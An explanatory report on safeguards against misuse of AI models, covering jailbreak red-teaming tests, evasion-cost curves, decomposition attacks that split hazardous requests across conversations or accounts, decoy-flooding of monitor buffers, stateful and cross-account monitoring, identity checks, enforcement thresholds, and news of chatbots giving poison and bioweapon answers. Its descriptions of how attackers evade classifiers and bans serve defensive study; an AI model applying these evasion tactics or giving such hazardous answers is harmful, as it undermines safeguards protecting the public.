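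The testers then try to get the model to answer the requests, wording them however they like. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. An evasion-cost curve shows how the total of a tester's grades grows with the time they spend. If a tester gets a full answer after ten hours, half an answer after fourteen and another full answer after fifteen, the curve reaches 1 at ten hours, 1.5 at fourteen and 2.5 at fifteen. The developer draws one curve per tester, combines the curves into a distribution and extends it beyond the number of requests tested.

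Adding up grades this way assumes that two half-answers help as much as one full answer, which is false if both omit the step the novice is stuck on.

### Charging testers for bans

If a developer actually banned its testers, they would lose much of their working time and the results would be more erratic. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers when they would have been banned, and adding the time they would have needed to get a new account. Testers also receive a penalty for each ban, so they have the same reason as an attacker to avoid attention.

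A separate team measures the cost of a new account by trying to get past the developer's identity checks. Testers can't try illegal methods, so experts estimate what those would cost. The developer needs to work out the cost of an account only once for a given set of checks.

Bans could easily take up more of an attacker's time than finding the jailbreak does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which people made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. One of them found a serious jailbreak after 30 hours, or about 3,400 attempts at the average pace. The count includes only testers who had more than 5% of their requests refused, so this person probably had at least 170 refusals. If every refusal counted as a flag, every six flags led to a ban, and each new account took six hours to get, bans would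 have added about 170 hours to the original 30.

A real attacker would lose less time to bans by working more carefully or practising on another company's model. Still, a test that leaves out bans probably makes evasion look much easier than it is, so it errs toward overstating the risk.

### Anthropic's public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had classifiers checking its requests and answers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told people whether each answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people passed the first question and together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Only four passed all eight, all of them on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic later estimated that each of the four needed at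 least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

The average of 50 hours excludes everyone who gave up. The 339 participants spent about 11 hours each on average, so at most a third of them can have worked 33 hours or more. Dividing the total time by the number of complete successes gives 925 hours per success, which is a better guide to the effort a whole population of attackers would need, because most of them would fail. A developer worried about its most capable attacker should use 33 hours.

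These figures give only a few points on the curve. The first answer evidently took little effort, since 339 people got it and the average participant spent only 11 hours on the whole challenge. Getting it did not make the later answers easy. The eighth took at least three hours of active work, even for people who had already answered the other seven, and testers needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader on the sixth.

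Getting answers to all eight questions also didn't require a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged that only one of the four people who succeeded had found one. A second person's technique was borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and the other two people's techniques did not meet the contest's definition.

The answers that passed were also incomplete, containing on average about 70% as many of the details on the grader's checklist as answers from a model without safeguards. On Clymer and colleagues' scale, eight such answers would count as roughly 5.6 full answers, which raises the average effort from about six hours per answer to about nine per full answer. The testers moved on as soon as they passed, so they might have got more detail with more work. But Anthropic's 24-person trial of a jailbreak also suggests that jailbroken answers can be much less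 useful than unrestricted ones.

### From eight answers to dozens

Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers to make a biological weapon, but its red-teaming challenge used only eight questions, and an earlier test used ten. Short lists are practical because each question needs its own grading checklist and may be dangerous to circulate. They also suit the search for universal jailbreaks, since a technique that works on eight varied questions will probably work on many others. An evasion-cost curve, however, has to include the cost of all the answers a non-expert would need, including those beyond the questions tested.

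The table extends the 50-hour average in three ways. The first assumes each later answer takes as long as the first eight did on average. The second assumes three hours for each, the least anyone spent on the eighth question. The third assumes the attacker now has a universal jailbreak and needs ten minutes to adapt it to each new question. The ten-minute figure is invented.

| Cost of each answer after the eighth | Total for 36 answers | Total for 300 answers |
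|---|---|---|
| 6.25 hours | 225 hours | 1,875 hours |
| 3 hours | 134 hours | 926 hours |
| 10 minutes | 55 hours | 99 hours |

The highest estimate is about four times the lowest for 36 answers and 19 times the lowest for 300. The challenge doesn't show which estimate is right, because it had only eight questions. A novice who wanted three answers a day would spend nine hours a day on evasion if each answer took three hours, but only half an hour if each took ten minutes. The lowest estimate would be less likely if the developer noticed the jailbreak and patched it.

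A developer could settle the matter by timing successful testers on another thirty questions. The developer would need only the few people who finished the first set, but they would be the most skilled and might be faster than a typical attacker.

A short test can also make a useful jailbreak look like a failure if it counts only jailbreaks that answer every question. Suppose a technique works on a random 70% of hazardous requests. It has only a 6% chance of working on all eight questions in a test, but an attacker who tried it on 36 questions could expect about 25 answers. In Anthropic's earlier test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions, and none found a jailbreak that answered all ten. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that answered only some of them would still have revealed a worrying gap.

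### What newer classifiers have changed

Cunningham and colleagues use a less strict measure, counting a jailbreak as high-risk if it answers at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A technique that works on 70% of requests has a 55% chance of passing that test. They compared four classifier systems using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

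| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average for the four |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 for the one |
| Quick check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average for the five |
| Check on the model's internal activity, then a stronger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

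The hours do not rise steadily as the systems improve, partly because some averages cover only jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, while others cover all high-risk jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare the number of high-risk jailbreaks per thousand attempts, which fell from 0.019 for the oldest system to 0.005 for the newest. This drop could also be partly luck, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

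Testers found no universal jailbreak in the newest system in 1,736 hours, which is encouraging but doesn't rule one out. The true rate could still be as high as one for every 580 hours, at the 95% confidence level. Results also depend on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

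Automation makes hours a less reliable measure of an attacker's effort, because an attacker can pay for computation instead of spending time. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 costs more than $14,000. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' model has up to $30,000, which could be enough. A developer using that model would have to give testers the same budget or estimate how many hours the money would save an attacker.

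Jailbreaks can also hinder attackers by making a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and tested it on graduate-level science. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would lose time following bad advice. A curve based only on the time taken to get past safeguards leaves out that lost time. The difference between the two jailbreaks also suggests that attackers could find ones that reduce accuracy less.

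### Scoring how much one technique unlocks

Developers need a way to describe a jailbreak that works on only some tasks. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. It combines scores for how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it.

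The second score is for breadth. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability gets 0, and the score rises with the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on. Anthropic reasons that a broad technique lets an attacker hit more targets and is more likely to help with every step of a multi-step attack.

A jailbreak that adds no capability beyond existing tools is rated level 0, however broad it is. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. For example, it might raise the level if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

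Three of the scores correspond roughly to parts of an evasion-cost curve. How easily an attacker can obtain the technique affects the time before the first answer. How easily they can use it affects the time each later answer takes, and breadth affects how many answers they can get before they need another technique. But the scale doesn't measure any of these in hours or requests, so a developer can't use it to draw the curve. A low breadth score could also understate the danger of a narrow jailbreak that supplies dozens of answers about the one hard stage in an attack.

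The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed a similar scale for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale rates a jailbreak's breadth from 0 to 3. A jailbreak scores 3 if it works on at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without being redesigned. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

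### Cautious and realistic tests

The same safeguards can produce very different curves depending on the rules of the test. Clymer and colleagues let testers answer questions in any order, which is cautious because testers can start with the easiest, while a real attacker needs answers in the order the work requires. Assigning questions in random order removes that advantage, but the random order might still be easier or harder than the real one. For a more realistic test, a developer could arrange the questions by stage and start different testers at different stages. The developer could also let testers choose the order but score each tester by the stage where they got the fewest answers.

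In Anthropic's challenge, people had to pass each question before moving to the next. Someone who got stuck on the fourth might have been able to get answers to the other seven, so the figure of four people out of 339 could understate how many could have gotten most of the answers.

Feedback made the challenge easier than a real attack. A tester could find out at once whether an answer was good enough, while an attacker would have to follow the instructions and see whether they worked. If each of the 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question had required a day of failed laboratory work, that question alone would have taken 40 days. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in deployment it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and fix the weaknesses those users had found.

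Clymer and colleagues consider three ways to handle wrong answers. The most realistic is to keep the correct answers secret and penalise testers heavily for each wrong submission, since a novice who acts on bad information loses time. Their main design also keeps the answers secret, but it doesn't penalise wrong submissions and lets testers submit once every five minutes. At that rate, 40 rounds of feedback would take a little over three hours. The most cautious design gives testers the correct answers in advance, so they can see where the model is wrong and press it for a correction. This design also works with repeat testers, who will learn the answers anyway.

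None of these precautions helps if the testers don't try hard. Anthropic offered no prize when the challenge began, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a critic who accused it of having "the community do your work for you with no reward". Two days later Anthropic offered $10,000 for the first complete set of answers and $20,000 for the first obtained with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 to the four people who finished, all after the prizes were announced, though they had also had more time by then.

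The prizes come to about $15 an hour when spread over all 3,700 hours. In May 2025 Anthropic calculated that its top bounty of $26,000 would pay $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find, but only someone certain to succeed could expect that rate. At the challenge's rate of 925 hours of work per success, the same bounty would pay about $28 an hour, which many skilled security researchers would turn down. Anthropic later raised its maximum to $35,000 and shifted the rewards towards more universal jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues also propose paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for evading the safeguards, replacing those who fall far behind, and excluding anyone with a financial stake in the model's release.

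It is easier to pay testers enough to motivate them than to give them as much time as an attacker might spend. A novice working eight hours a day for 140 days, as in the earlier example, would have 1,120 hours, or 30% of the time that all 339 participants spent in total. The best testers are surely more skilled than that novice, which makes the test more cautious, but a week is too short to show what months of persistence could achieve. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that testing continue throughout deployment, and that testers be free to spend months on a single line of attack and to look for jailbreaks that other people have published or put up for sale.

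## Experiments on monitoring users over time

Bans and enforcement thresholds work only if a developer can recognise hazardous requests and link those made by the same person. Attackers can prevent this by making each request look harmless or by spreading requests across several accounts. Researchers have tested defences against both tactics, mainly *stateful* monitoring, which assesses a user's history as well as the latest message.

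### When every request looks harmless

Suppose the bakery's novice never mentions a wedding. On Monday the novice calls to ask how to keep a sponge moist for three days, on Wednesday how to stop a heavy cake from crushing the one below it, and on Friday which icing holds its shape in a warm room. The staff see no reason to note any of these calls, so the novice can learn to make the whole cake without coming close to six notes.

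An attacker can do the same with an AI model by sending requests that look like a student's or an engineer's. Even the lowest enforcement threshold won't stop a user whose requests never trigger a flag.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker can gain by splitting a question into harmless-looking parts. They assembled 50 hard biology questions that well-guarded models mostly refuse and that a small, unguarded model gets wrong. The small model then split each question, put the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5 got 1.3% of the questions right when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. With up to twelve requests per question, the attacker got 50.6% right. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

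A detector that sees one request at a time performs poorly when someone splits a harmful project across several requests. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, on this attack. They measured the chance that it rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and Llama Guard scored 0.60. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76, compared with 0.89 for jailbreaks after similar training. A developer might therefore count jailbreak attempts fairly well and still miss most of a project that someone has split up.

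Spreading the parts of a harmful project over separate conversations helps the attacker further. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried two harmful projects on nine models, counting an attempt as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the whole project was in one prompt, 26% when the parts followed one another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Splitting the project made no meaningful difference with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

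### Rolling windows and buffers

The simplest stateful monitor uses a rolling window of a user's most recent requests. A classifier reads them together and judges whether they are harmful in combination. Because the classifier can read only a limited amount at once, Brown and colleagues assume a window of fewer than 100 requests. The monitor worked well when about half of the attacker's requests were harmful, but an attacker can pad the history with innocent ones. If one request in 100 is harmful and the window holds 30, it will contain no harmful requests about three-quarters of the time.

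Brown and colleagues instead use a buffer that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history, however old they are. A language model reads the buffer and labels the user harmful or benign. In tests on histories of 10 to 400 requests, Llama-3-70B scored 0.86 with the buffer, up from 0.71 when it classified requests one at a time. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends heavily on which model reads the buffer.

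A score of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans. When Brown and colleagues set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful users, its precision (the share of flags that were correct) was between 13% and 19%, or four to seven false flags for every correct one. Precision hardly changed whether one in ten of an attacker's requests was harmful or one in 4,000. This is odd, because at the lower rate even a history of 400 requests would usually contain nothing harmful. The figures may mostly reflect the share of simulated users who were attackers, which would be much smaller in a real population.

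An attacker who wants three useful answers a day and pads each with 99 innocent requests has to send 300 requests a day, about nine times as many as the biologist in the earlier example. Few people would do that by hand, but a script could do it easily, and the traffic might look like that of an ordinary customer running a coding agent.

An attacker can also fill a buffer with decoys. Isak and Dressman tested this on a 20-message buffer by adding copies of one suspicious conversation to the history. With 25 copies, the monitor caught 43% of attacks, down from 59%, because the copies displaced evidence of the other stages.

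### Counting components instead of requests

Isak and Dressman propose recording what a user has obtained. For each kind of attack, experts list the components it requires. After every conversation, a language model reads the assistant's output and ticks off any components it contains. Ticks are permanent, and a repeated component adds no new tick. The monitor flags the user once they have a set fraction of the components for any one attack. At the bakery, a caller who asked about icing ten times would have one tick, while one who asked once each about sponge, supports, icing and transport would have four.

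In 336 test scenarios, this monitor caught 75.0% of attacks. The 20-message buffer caught 72.0%, and a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%. Precision was about 95% for all three. If half the scenarios were attacks, the three-point advantage over the buffer amounts to about five attacks, which could easily be due to chance. Looking across conversations improved detection much more. The new monitor was also more robust to decoys, catching 66% of attacks with 25 decoy copies in the history, down from 73%.

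A list of components can't reveal an attack that nobody has thought of. The harmless examples in the test came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, but a working virologist might collect many of the components on a biological list in a normal month. Precision would therefore probably be lower among the users whom a developer most needs to judge correctly.

### What a window should cover, and what to add up

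Anthropic expects a non-expert's attempt at a biological weapon to take weeks or months, so a monitor should track each user's requests for at least that long. A limit that resets with every conversation or every day would miss most of the attempt. Some services may not keep even a short record of minor violations. In *The Violation State* (2026), a tester broke copyright rules in more than 30 conversations on one service without receiving a warning or any visible extra scrutiny, though the service may have had checks that were too slow to take effect during the test.

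Lengthening the window makes a simple count of flags less useful. A threshold of three flags in one month would catch 11% of the patient attackers described earlier, who spread 100 requests over ten months. Applying the same threshold to all ten months would catch 88%, but the biologist, who averages one false flag a month, would collect about ten and almost certainly be banned. Raising the threshold to 20 would spare nearly all such biologists but miss almost every attacker.

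A suspicion score can combine pieces of evidence that are each too weak to justify a flag. Suppose a user sends twenty requests, each twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent user. No single request is worth flagging, but if the requests are independent, the whole set is about a million (2^20) times more likely to come from an attacker. If one user in a million is an attacker, this user then has about a 50% chance of being one.

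Requests from one person are rarely independent. A virologist's twenty questions about one virus are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, so a developer that multiplied them as if they were independent would wrongly flag many virologists. Innocent requests also shouldn't cancel out suspicious ones, or attackers could clear their records by sending harmless requests. Developers can avoid this second problem by keeping a record of the most suspicious requests or a list of distinct components.

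The score also has to rise quickly. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, monitors were poor at flagging split-up projects in time. These projects had a median of seven parts, and some had only three.

A developer would do best to use an accumulated score to choose which users a human should review, and to reserve a simple count for blatant requests, since two or three of those may justify action.

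### Linking requests across accounts

All of these monitors assume that the developer knows which requests belong to one user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They built a cyberattack in which one AI model divides a task among agents, as if each agent were using a different account. Each agent receives only a narrow job that looks like ordinary engineering. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks.

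Their own monitor gives each request a suspicion score. It then converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether they form a single attack. This review is rare, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

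Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They don't report precision, but the last column gives an upper limit on it, based on the share of harmless conversations that the monitor interrupts.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (recall) | Harmless conversations interrupted | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
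| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% | 79% |
| 10 | Linked across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% | 76% to 81% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% | 40% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% | 40% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% | 10% |
| 100 | Linked across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% | 19% |

Linking accounts helps, but it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. If there are 10,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, interrupting 1.47% of the harmless ones would produce at least 147 false alarms for each correct one.

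Linking also leads to earlier detection. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, linking reduced the number of harmful turns before detection, near the worst case, from 37.2 with a standard monitor to 25.4. An attack that needed only 20 turns could still finish before being detected. The turns were steps in cyberattacks, so these figures can't be compared directly with the number of answers a biological attack would take.

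Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and groupings spent two months trying to evade it. They found that changing names and vocabulary could scatter an attack across several groups and delay detection, so Brown and colleagues let the monitor compare each request with several related groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them under new accounts. Such reuse can therefore help a monitor that compares accounts, though it breaks the independence assumption behind simple estimates of the chance of catching an attacker.

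A monitor can even link requests without account data. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system to recognise parts of the same harmful project from their content alone. A second, unmodified system independently checks that the requests are similar, to avoid linking innocent people who ask about related subjects. TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful projects that were not in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. If that rate applies to each request, the biologist could still get up to two false flags a month.

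But linking by content has limits. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that monitoring weakens when a service can't tell which accounts belong to the same attacker.

### Identity checks

A limit on each account is a poor substitute for a limit on each person. Suppose an attacker needs 36 answers, the monitors flag each request with a probability of 5%, and the developer acts on the third flag. With one account, the attacker has a 27% chance of reaching three flags. With three accounts and twelve requests on each, the chance that any account reaches three flags is about 6%. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, up to three Claude accounts can share one number, so this attacker would need only one number for all three accounts.

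Counting by account can also be too strict. Ten biologists who share a laboratory's account would collect ten times as many false flags as one. A company that builds an app on a model may send requests from thousands of people through one account, which is why OpenAI asks such companies to attach an identifier for each end user. If several attackers pool their answers, the developer needs to add up what the whole group has received, even if it has correctly identified each member.

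Checking government documents makes extra accounts harder to get. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking for photo identification, and sometimes a live selfie, for a few uses of Claude. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a policy that took effect in July lets the company ask for identification from a small number of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may still ban a verified user for repeated violations.

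Since April 2025, OpenAI has used identity documents to verify organisations that want its advanced models through its API. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An attacker with one passport could therefore still verify about four organisations a year, unless OpenAI linked them or refused the passport after a ban.

Attackers can also use forged or borrowed documents. Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction* reports that in a survey, cryptocurrency firms, which have long had to identify customers, worried most about document fraud, ahead of AI-generated impersonation.

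Identity checks and long monitoring windows also burden honest users. Anthropic's identity check does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs, so someone without a current physical document can't pass it. An outside company, Persona, holds the images users submit. Long monitoring windows add to the privacy risk, because a leak of months of requests stored with users' legal names could do a lot of damage.

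The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that broad identification rules would hinder speech and innovation, and that regulators would struggle to separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work. Security researchers might leave or avoid the field to escape scrutiny. Cato would rather test alternatives first, such as stronger penalties and better-funded enforcement, but accepts that identity checks may make sense in limited domains, like early access to the most advanced systems. Redwood Research's proposal for a separate biology service for identified users would presumably be easier to defend on these grounds than passport checks for everyone.

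In a less intrusive check, an outside firm could give each person a random code and send only that code to the developer, releasing the name if a case became serious enough to report to the police. To enforce a per-user limit, the developer mostly needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes a similar arrangement for age checks, in which the company receives only a pass or fail and never sees the document.

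## What developers do and what enforcement has shown

A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can lose access to them because of what its customers ask. OpenAI introduced this policy for its API, the programming interface such companies use, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Under the published procedure, a classifier sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

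OpenAI publishes a seven-day window but does not say how many high-risk requests lead to a warning, or what makes a request high-risk. As a rough estimate, an attacker who got three useful answers a day, the rate in Clymer and colleagues' example, could collect 21 in seven days if the system flagged the requests without blocking them. That is fewer than the dozens Anthropic expects a non-expert to need, but the attacker would also have any answers received before the warning.

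The week presumably gives an honest company time to find the customer responsible, since an immediate cut-off would also affect everyone else who uses its app. If the company itself is the attacker, the warning helps it by revealing that its current disguise isn't working.

### Blocking one user of an app

To avoid shutting down a whole app, OpenAI lets companies attach a safety identifier to each request. Each identifier is a fixed code for one end user. The company makes it by scrambling the user's email address or internal username, so OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are.

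When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may first hold back each answer until extra checks are complete. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier from its models, and it says it currently has no way to unblock one. A biologist blocked by mistake therefore has no remedy under that identifier. A determined attacker will try to open a new account with the app. OpenAI asks companies to prevent this, so the block's effectiveness depends on the app's registration checks.

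User identifiers are optional, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that the company may withdraw access from a developer who declines to use them after repeated harmful biology requests. A dishonest developer could also invent a new identifier for every request. Thirty-six hazardous requests would then appear to come from 36 different people, and none of them would reach a threshold of two. The organisation's total would still be 36, which is a good reason to count hazardous requests per organisation as well as per user.

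Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no record of what the model writes for them. OpenAI still screens those answers for biological and chemical dangers as the model produces them. It could count flags without keeping the text, but it could not run a monitor that depends on rereading months of a user's history.

### From warnings to bans

People who use ChatGPT directly have accounts with OpenAI itself. For GPT-5, the company said it used automated systems and human experts on biological threats to find and ban users trying to create such a threat. It also tries to stop banned users from returning under other accounts, and may tell the police in extreme cases. The human experts are necessary because the automated monitor makes many mistakes on hard cases. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 84% of the dangerous biology content, but 35% of what it flagged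 was not dangerous.

OpenAI relies on enforcement to handle what its other safeguards miss. It argued in 2025 that if a harmful answer reached a user, it would detect this and respond before the misuse led to severe harm. The argument depends on its expectation that an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent probing. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the same reason for thinking detection and intervention are feasible.

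Tests of GPT-5 gave this argument some support. In a public red-teaming competition with 28,367 attempts, the system blocked participants once every four messages on average. If each block counted as a flag, the bakery's rule of six would end a typical participant's access after about 24 messages. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI replied that anyone developing it would have set off numerous flags and eventually been banned. But an attacker can develop a jailbreak on accounts they are willing to lose, then use it on one with no flags.

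The rules for GPT-6 Astra are more graduated. OpenAI says that accounts reaching defined risk thresholds may receive deeper automated review and sometimes human review. Repeated attempts to get practical help with a biological weapon or to chain software exploits together can count against an account. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict the most dangerous capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

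In one new measure, OpenAI trained Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy that it can turn on for users it considers high-risk. Under this policy, the model gives only safe answers to a wider range of biology questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and it refuses most of the ambiguous cybersecurity tasks it would normally do. OpenAI also lets its monitors consider more context for these users in cybersecurity.

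A developer can act on weaker evidence when the measure is milder. In the earlier example, an attacker makes 100 hazardous requests in a month, each with a 5% chance of being flagged, while a biologist gets one false flag a month on average. The table shows a hypothetical response for each of three thresholds.

| Flags in a month | Response | Chance that the attacker reaches it | Chance that the biologist reaches it |
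|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closer monitoring | 99.4% | 63% |
| 3 | Stricter refusals | 88% | 8% |
| 5 | Human review and possible ban | 56% | 0.4% |

Monitoring 63% of biologists more closely for a few weeks might be acceptable, but banning them would be absurd. Closer monitoring would also make the later steps come sooner. If it raises the chance of a flag from 5% to 20% per request, the first flag still comes at about request 20, but the third comes at about request 30 instead of 60.

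Stricter refusals also make the model much less useful for the work of security researchers whose accounts are placed in the restricted group. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

### Different limits for vetted users

A request that is alarming from a stranger may be routine from a vaccine laboratory. Developers can therefore check some users in advance and let them ask more. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is open to organisations, and OpenAI considers the institution, the intended use and the monitoring in place. Its cybersecurity programme also takes individuals who verify their identity.

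Astra does far more for vetted users. On OpenAI's tests of writing code to prove that a software flaw is exploitable, it completed 2.4% of tasks with standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders. On simulated attacks meant to test a client's defences, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The exemption is still narrow, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber tasks. OpenAI also continues monitoring and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help for everyone.

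Anthropic's October 2024 policy likewise allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equal assurance. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

With such a programme, a developer needs at least two enforcement thresholds. If the biologist's permitted questions no longer count as flags, a few flags from that account are much stronger evidence of misuse than before, so the threshold for vetted users can be lower for questions that are still forbidden. The main new danger is account theft, because someone who takes over a vetted account gets its permissions without passing any checks. OpenAI includes this possibility in its threat model and requires members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

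### Why the number stays secret

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many hazardous requests lead to a restriction or a ban, and no other developer appears to either. OpenAI's word "defined" implies that it has thresholds. OpenAI keeps the details of its safeguards in an internal report, partly because publishing them might help attackers.

That concern is reasonable. Suppose the developer acts on a user's third flag in a month, and the model refuses every flagged request. An attacker who knows this can stop for the month after the second flag. If each request has a 5% chance of being flagged, the attacker will have made 40 requests on average by then, 38 of them undetected. Three months of this would yield about 114 answers and no penalty.

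Developers may not be able to keep the ban threshold secret for long, because an attacker can open a few throwaway accounts, send blatantly hazardous requests from them and see when each is banned. Hiding which requests are flagged would protect the developer better than hiding the threshold, but the developer can't do this if it also blocks flagged requests. Publishing a single threshold might also mislead, because OpenAI says it weighs several signals and uses different thresholds for different products.

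The case for disclosing enforcement thresholds is that outsiders currently can't tell whether a developer acts on the third flag or the thirtieth. If 5% of hazardous requests are flagged, the third flag comes on average at the 60th such request and the thirtieth at the 600th. If harm takes dozens of answers, acting on the third flag wouldn't reliably prevent it, and acting on the thirtieth would almost certainly be too late. Honest researchers also can't tell how close they are to losing access.

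A developer could give the number to an outside auditor without publishing it. OpenAI has already shared other sensitive material in a similar way. It showed selected third parties its detailed biological attack scenarios, and gave the UK AI Security Institute its policy on biological content and the design of its GPT-5 monitor.

### Hundreds of users who asked about weapons and poisons

According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and that some had received detailed answers. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, adds that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some "deadly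 accurate". OpenAI's staff thought a high-school biology student could have followed them.

OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, that it designs its models to decline harmful requests, and that it refers users to the police when it judges them a credible real-world danger. Mediafax's *WSJ* (2026) describes one exchange in which a user got detailed instructions for making ricin, a potent poison, and also mentioned killing their parents. OpenAI banned that account too but did not alert the police.

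The Journal also reported a dispute over how often the models should refuse. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 but lowered the rating that autumn, even though employees kept finding troubling answers after the model's release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers.

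"Hundreds" among several hundred million users is roughly one in a million, and even fewer asked about anything that could kill on a large scale. Some may have been curious or testing the system. People made similar requests of Claude, Gemini and Grok, and Mediafax notes that it was unclear whether these were real attempts. The figure therefore gives some idea of how many people make such requests, but is very weak evidence of how many intend to act on them.

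The reports also leave out how many answers each person received before the ban. Someone banned after one detailed answer about a poison may already have had enough information to kill a person, and no per-user limit would have helped. One answer about growing a virus would probably have left the person a long way from a weapon.

The decision not to notify anyone would also defeat Redwood Research's proposed rule, which tightens safeguards once more than three FBI investigations are open. A company that bans people but refers none of them to law enforcement will never trigger the rule, however many attempts it detects.

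A case in Canada shows the same gap between banning and reporting. In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse detection, which scans for signs that a user may be furthering violence, flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company banned it without telling the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge the following February, before dying by suicide. Detection worked, but a ban only stops a user from getting help from one company. The attack wasn't biological, and nothing suggests that a lower limit on requests would have prevented it. It is impossible to know whether a report to the police would have.

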